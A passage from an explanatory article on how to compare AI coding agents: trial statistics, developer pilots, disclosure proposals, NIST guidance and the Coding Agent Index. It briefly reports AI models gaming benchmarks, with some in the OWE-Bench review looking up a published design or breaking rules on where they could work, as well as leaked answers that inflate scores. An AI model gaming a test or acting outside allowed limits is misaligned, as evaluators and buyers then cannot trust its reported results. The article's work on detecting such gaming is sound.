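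Running each task several times also shows how dependable a tool is. DeepSWE-preview, a model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested (not the DeepSWE benchmark), solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The last figure matters to a team that wants to leave an agent working overnight.

### When the result is a tie

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't mean that two tools are equal. In the 100-task example, the 90% interval for A's lead runs from 0.4 to 15.6 points, so the trial is inconclusive. Liu and Han call two harnesses equivalent within 5 points only if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5. If the tools disagree on 22% of tasks, that takes about 240 tasks even when the measured lead is exactly zero. The team should choose this margin before it sees the results. Liu and Han narrowed theirs afterwards, from 10 points to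 5, which is less of a concern than widening it because it made the test harder to pass.

The right response to an inconclusive result depends on the decision the team faces. If the team already uses B and needs a 15-point lead to justify switching, A's 8-point lead is a reason to stay, and only the very top of the interval reaches 15. If the team has no tool yet and the two cost the same, it should take A, because the best estimate favours it and a wrong choice would do little harm. Requiring p < 0.05 in that case would mean ignoring the only evidence available.

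If more evidence is worth the money, the team can draw more tasks from the original list and run all the tools on them. It should decide how many tasks to add in advance. If it adds ten at a time and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, each check is another chance for a difference to appear by luck, and the team will eventually declare a winner between two equal tools far more than 5% of the time.

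You can choose between equivalent tools by comparing their cost per solved task, their speed and the share of their answers that both work and are secure. If those are close too, keeping the current tool avoids the cost of switching.

### Step 8: Pilot the finalists

The trial measures what a tool does alone with a written ticket. It leaves out the time developers spend explaining, correcting and waiting, so real developers should try the last two candidates, assigned at random. Randomising by task suits small teams, because each developer then uses both tools. The developer writes down the task and estimates how long it will take before a random draw assigns the tool. If the draw came first, people would save the awkward jobs for the tool they prefer.

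Timing should continue until the change is merged. In METR's earlier study, developers completed 246 timed tasks and felt faster with AI tools but were slower. According to tianpan.co (2026), they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent much of their time understanding, checking and cleaning up its output. Developers' opinions are worth collecting, because a tool they dislike will go unused, but they can't replace timing.

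Each task should count toward the tool it was randomly assigned to, even if the developer gives up and switches to the other one. Otherwise, the second tool would be credited with a success and the first tool's failure would go unrecorded. The main result should be hours per assigned task or lasting changes per developer-week, not an acceptance rate.

Pilots need more tasks than most teams expect because working times vary so much. If two thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median, a pilot needs about 300 tasks per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in speed. Comparing each developer only with themselves, and adjusting for estimates made before tasks were randomly assigned, can reduce that number considerably. A pilot of 30 tasks will mostly reveal practical obstacles, such as a tool that can't run the company's build, and one of those may settle the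 choice.

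## What a published comparison should report

A trial on a company's own code takes weeks, so most buyers will also rely on published comparisons, which often lack the details a reader needs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon trying to decide which one to cite and still weren't sure. The two reports had used different harnesses, and one of the harnesses had since changed but kept the same name.

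### Four proposals

Four recent proposals list what a published score should come with.

Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a second score for any cleaner subset of the benchmark. Vendors' internal benchmarks would need a trail too.

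Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require every submission to state the model, the harness version, the task set version and an "environment hash". A hash is a short code computed from a file or a whole test machine, and it changes if anything in the original changes. Each submission should also include at least one run that changes something other than the model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a "Harness Card" whose seven headings cover limits and isolation, tools, what stays in the model's input, retry rules, logs, self-checks and permissions. They accept two designs for comparing models. Testers can run every model in one disclosed harness, or run at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how the ranking changes.

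Moghadasi and Ghaderi use five fields: the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a count of each kind of failure. They also ask for the date of the run, because a provider can switch a model name to a newer model without notice.

| | Audit trail | Submission facts | Harness Card | Five fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Review, removals, hidden requirements | Version | Same tasks for every pairing | Version, subset, grader |
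| Harness | – | Version | Full description | Version, instructions, tools, limits |
| Second result | Score on the cleaner part | One non-model change | Two models in two harnesses | – |
| Leakage checks | Yes | – | – | – |
| Cost | – | – | – | Tokens, time, dollars |
| Uncertainty | Yes | – | Spread between models and harnesses | – |

None of the four lists asks for acceptance or security figures, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi deliberately leave out contamination. They reason that contamination explains why scores are high, while missing details explain why scores for the same model differ. But leaked answers can also make scores differ. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing the environment lowered Composer 2.5's score by 7.6 points and Opus 4.6's by only 0.2.

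Current practice falls well short of these lists. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 benchmark papers on their five fields, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, simpler benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported any cost or identified the exact test environment. The averages are rough because one person did all the scoring. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got a zero for its harness, although its researchers tested models without an agent harness, and the auditors concede that "not applicable" would have been a reasonable mark.

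*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) applies a similar scheme for leakage to 41 documents, including 12 system cards (the reports vendors publish with new models). It scores only the first capability result in each document, so that a card with fifty results has no advantage over a report with one. A vendor that says its score is clean without naming a method gets credit under only one heading. Using somebody else's benchmark doesn't excuse a vendor, because whoever reports a score can always say whether the benchmark's tasks are old and public.

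### How strong is the case for the Harness Card?

Zhang and colleagues go further than the others, arguing that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when the models have similar ability. In the public results they cite, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in the same harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%.

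They also ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and the models' order kept changing from one harness to another. If a rerun changes the outcome on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's study, three equally good models would show a variance of about 2.2 in this design, close to the measured average of 2.4. The models were therefore about tied, so their order could easily change between harnesses.

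The harnesses, however, were built to differ. The minimal one had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long history. Liu and Han found much smaller gaps between three harnesses that people actually use. The 7.8 is therefore not evidence that a buyer should worry more about the harness than the model. A comparison should still disclose the harness, because a gain of 8.5 to 13 points from it is large enough to mislead anyone who credits it to the model.

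In October, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) went further, calling for performance, resource use and safety results for each pairing of model and harness, and for a record of any changes the harness makes to itself during a run.

### Government guidance and formal standards

The most relevant official text is NIST AI 800-2, a draft. NIST presented it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. It still appears to be the current version. Its three groups of practices cover defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft applies to AI agents as well as models, and NIST expects it to help people who buy AI as well as those who test it. The practices are voluntary and aren't specific to coding.

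The AI institutes of nine countries and the EU finished their first joint guidance in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance, from NAAIMES (2026), does not cover tests of agents, for which it refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft. In February, CAISI described a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks, none of them about coding.

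NIST has also moved towards other designs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations build their own tests instead of one-size-fits-all tests. A November draft, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about how much AI improves what people can do ("SI" is the US administration's term for AI). This is closer to the pilot with real developers than to a benchmark.

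The formal standards that buyers are most likely to encounter don't measure coding tools. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a certified vendor can still have a poor coding tool. MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures the speed of AI hardware, but its rules are a useful precedent. In its closed division all entrants must run the same model, while in its open division they may change it. A coding leaderboard could likewise have one table for models in a fixed harness and another for products as shipped.

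### A working standard: the Coding Agent Index

The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis is the nearest thing to a common standard already in use, and OpenAI has cited it in a launch table. Each row is an "agent variant": a harness, a model and their settings. If a vendor offers a tool at two effort levels, each level gets its own row. Version 2.1, the current one, combines three benchmarks:

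| Benchmark | Tasks | Work | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changing a real project's code | 0 if it fails a blocker, otherwise 70% to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Jobs on the command line | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Questions about a codebase | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

Each variant attempts every task three times, for 966 attempts in all. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at each task, then the tasks in each benchmark, then the three benchmarks.

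The index gives its benchmarks equal weight, so individual tasks count for different amounts. Solving one more Terminal-Bench task adds half a point to the index, about twice the most a FrontierCode task can add. A third of the index comes from answering questions, which matters little to a team that only wants patches. The FrontierCode part is an average score, not a pass rate, so a tool that scores 45 may have passed the blockers on anywhere from 45% to 64% of its attempts.

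The index's published method gives no margin of error. If tasks are independent, the standard error of an index score can be as high as 2.9 points, so a lead of about one point is weak evidence of a real difference. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Opus 5 by 1.1 points on an earlier version of the index.

An attempt scores zero if it crashes, runs out of time or ends in a safety refusal. If the tool switches to a weaker model and finishes, the attempt counts like any other. That suits an index of products, since customers get the weaker model's answer too, but the score then partly reflects the weaker model's performance. Artificial Analysis also publishes how often refusals occur. A blocked rate of 2% means that refusals lowered the tool's score by at most 2 points.

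Artificial Analysis's refusal rule can make a tool with an erratic safety filter look dependable on both its score and its refusal rate. When the provider's filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis runs it again, up to ten times, and scores zero only if every run is blocked. If a filter randomly blocked half of all requests for some task, developers would often run into it, but the chance of all eleven runs being blocked would be only 1 in 2,048. The refusal rate doesn't count the replaced runs either.

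Artificial Analysis reports cost per task, so readers have to divide it by the pass rate on each benchmark to get the cost per solved task. It calculates cost from each model's typical share of stored input, which it measures continuously, so a listed cost can change even if nobody has run the tool again. The index has no security component.

### Eight versions in seven months

| Version | Began (2026) | Main changes |
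|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE replaced the SWE-Bench Pro tasks |
| 1.2 | July | Answers to questions had to meet every criterion to score |
| 1.3 | July | Adjusted that scoring to match Scale AI's method |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with all 89 tasks; cheating attempts scored zero |
| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 harder tasks; DeepSWE 1.1; new grading for questions |
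| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 replaced DeepSWE; a new judge model and 127 reworded criteria for questions |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0; Terminal-Bench 4.1; new cost calculation |

None of the three original benchmarks remains unchanged. Moving to version 1.1 raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, although the tool was the same.

Scoring rules matter as much as tasks. The question benchmark has 1,306 criteria for 124 tasks, about 10.5 per answer. A tool that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score 95% if answers earned credit for each criterion. Under the rule that an answer must meet all of them, it would score about 58%, and its index score would be 12 points lower.

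No single correction can convert old scores into new ones, because a new benchmark version affects each tool differently. In Cognition's results, moving from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0 lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 10.5 points and SWE-2's by 26.1. If their scores fell by the same amounts in Artificial Analysis' runs, Astra would lose 3.5 points on the index and SWE-2 8.7. Artificial Analysis advises comparing scores only within the current set of benchmarks. To show progress between May and November, a tester would have to run the May tool on the November version of the benchmark.

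Artificial Analysis used a better method when it switched to Terminal-Bench 4.1. It regraded the tools' saved output with the corrected tests and ignored score changes that came only from variation between grading runs, so the remaining changes came from the corrections. This method works only when the tasks stay the same.

### The criteria

The table below combines the four proposals with the problems described so far. The proposals don't cover acceptance or security, so those rows come from the studies of those measures.

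| Item | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Dated model name, harness version, effort level, added instructions, date of the run | Crediting the model with a gain from the harness or a higher setting |
| Benchmark | Version, number of tasks, list of excluded tasks, grader version | Subtracting scores that come from different tasks |
| Setup | Network access, memory, time and spending limits, hash of the test environment | Mistaking a difference between machines for one between tools |
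| Correctness | First-attempt pass rate, attempts per task, how the tester chose the answer that counted | Comparing one tool's first try with another's best of four |
| Faulty tests | Who reviewed the tasks, how many were faulty, the score with and without them | Rewarding tools that guess unstated requirements |
| Refusals and failures | Number of refusals, crashes, timeouts and answers from a fallback model, and how each counted | Hiding failures, or crediting one model with another's work |
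| Leakage | Age of the tasks, how the tester sealed the environment, number of transcripts reviewed and scores removed | Mistaking a remembered or copied fix for ability |
| Acceptance | Numerator, denominator, period, and the share that somebody other than the user reviewed | Comparing shares of different things |
| Security | Share of all tasks with working and secure answers, the pass rate, how the tester chose tasks and looked for flaws | Calling a tool safe because it rarely produces working code |
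| Cost | Cost per solved task, failures included, the prices used, and the running time | Choosing a cheap tool that usually fails |
| Uncertainty | Interval based on the number of tasks, number of runs, result for each task | Treating luck as a lead |
| Selection | Every benchmark the vendor ran, the source of rivals' scores, any commercial interest | Judging a tool by its best result |

The most useful thing to report is the result for each task. Readers can then test whether a lead is more than chance, drop tasks that turn out to be faulty, or compare two tools on the tasks they share. Vendors can publish these results even for private benchmarks by replacing task names with numbers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) could recalculate scores for only five of the benchmarks it audited, because only those had public results for each task. Removing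 just the tasks with major faults moved the scores enough to matter for rankings, so the paper recommends publishing a corrected score next to the raw one.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives an example of a leakage entry. Fourteen models attempted 26 tasks eight times each, and the benchmark's builders reviewed all 2,912 attempts. They set eight scores to zero, six because the model had looked up a published design and two because it had broken the rules on where it could work. They named the five models affected and reported how much each one's score changed. The largest change was 0.13 percentage points, and no rank changed. They also say that finding no cheating doesn't prove there was none. They calculated their intervals from the spread between the 26 task averages, so that each model's 208 attempts weren't treated as 208 separate tasks.

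The full list takes up little space. An invented example:

> Tool X 3.2, with model M of 14 October at its default effort, attempted 200 private tasks three times each between 3 and 6 November, on machines with network access only to the model. It passed 61% of attempts (95% interval 54% to 68%). In 28% of attempts, the code both worked and passed the security tests. The cost per solved task, including the cost of failed attempts, was $2.90 at list prices. Four of the 600 attempts ended in refusals, which scored zero. Reviewers read every passing transcript and removed three passes. They also found nine faulty tasks, and the score is 63% without them. Results for each task, and for the two rival tools in the same setup, are in the attached file.

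### Stale benchmarks, private tasks and the price of disclosure

A reporting standard that names a benchmark will soon require scores from a test that models have seen in training. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after creating it, and its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted five months. The table avoids this problem by naming no benchmarks, although its rows can also become outdated. For example, the row on fallback models would have made little sense before vendors began using weaker models to answer refused requests.

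Frequently replacing benchmarks also makes it impossible for readers to compare tools over time. Running a few tools on both the old and new versions would at least show how much of a change in scores came from the benchmark. Vendors can train their models to do well on any measure people watch, but this is harder when they must report correctness, security and cost together, because a shortcut that improves one may worsen another.

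Outsiders can't check private tasks, so an audit trail helps only if readers trust whoever wrote it. For example, when Artificial Analysis runs the private FrontierCode tasks itself, it checks Cognition's scores but not the tests behind them.

A public body could hold the test tasks. NIST has started a voluntary programme called AITE that tests submitted models on data their makers haven't seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes. The programme begins with vision models, and NIST warns against reading too much into its first results. A version for coding tools would need a regular supply of new tasks and staff who could check them.

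**An index can hide differences between tools.** Suppose tool A scores 30 on FrontierCode, 60 on Terminal-Bench and 60 on the questions, and tool B scores 45, 50 and 49. A leads on the index by 50 to 48, but a team that wants mergeable patches should strongly prefer B. Artificial Analysis publishes the three scores separately and warns that the tool with the highest index isn't the best for every kind of work. An index is still useful for drawing up a shortlist if the buyer then checks the separate scores.

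Only some of the rows are expensive to report. A tester already has the version numbers, settings, limits and results for each task, so publishing them costs almost nothing. The smallest design that Zhang and colleagues accept, two models, each in two harnesses, needs 400 runs on 100 tasks, which would cost about $700 at the $1.75 a run in Arjmandi's study.

Reviewing tasks takes the most time. The 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total. Small research groups can't spend that long, but they can still help the reader by saying that nobody has reviewed their tasks. Gorinova and colleagues answer a similar objection, that testing the parts of a coding agent separately costs too much, by arguing that choosing systems on misleading signals costs more. The same argument applies to disclosure.

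Vendors may also refuse to publish a harness's instructions because rivals could copy them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scheme accepts a hash instead of the text. A vendor could publish the hash of the instructions it used in the benchmark, and an auditor with access to the product could confirm that customers get the same instructions.

A vendor can also fill in every row honestly and still mislead readers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that they score what a paper discloses, not whether its result is right. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure may not stop a vendor from choosing the harness that makes its model look best. The last row of the table reduces this risk, but outsiders can rarely verify that row because only the vendor knows which results it left out.

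### Who could enforce it

Leaderboard operators can act fastest because they can reject submissions. Terminal-Bench already requires transcripts of every passing attempt, and Gorinova and colleagues want versions and settings required in the same way. But operators have no power over launch announcements, so a vendor that finds the rules inconvenient can publish its own table. Some organisations that run benchmarks also sell coding tools. Scientific reviewers have similar power over papers, and Zhang and colleagues want them to ask about the harness as routinely as they ask about a model's settings.

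**Buyers** can influence vendors that leaderboards can't. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. A company that spends millions on licences can make the table a condition of bidding and ignore any score that arrives without it. A team of ten lacks that leverage, but it benefits if larger customers insist, because the vendor will probably publish the same table for everyone.

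Public procurement could have the most influence, since agencies buy in large quantities under written rules, but those rules can become outdated. For instance, eu-LISA's 2026 report on coding tools calls SWE-bench Verified state of the art and says that leading models solve about 77% of it. The report cites a news article from 27 February, four days after OpenAI declared the benchmark unfit for comparing the strongest models. The agency does warn about contamination, and most of the industry still quoted the same scores at the time. But a tender that required a minimum score on SWE-bench Verified would have favoured models that had memorised the answers.

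A tender should specify what vendors must report, but the agency should wait to choose the benchmark until it evaluates the bids. The tender could require results for each task, an independent rerun of a sample, and notice of any change to the model or the harness during the contract.
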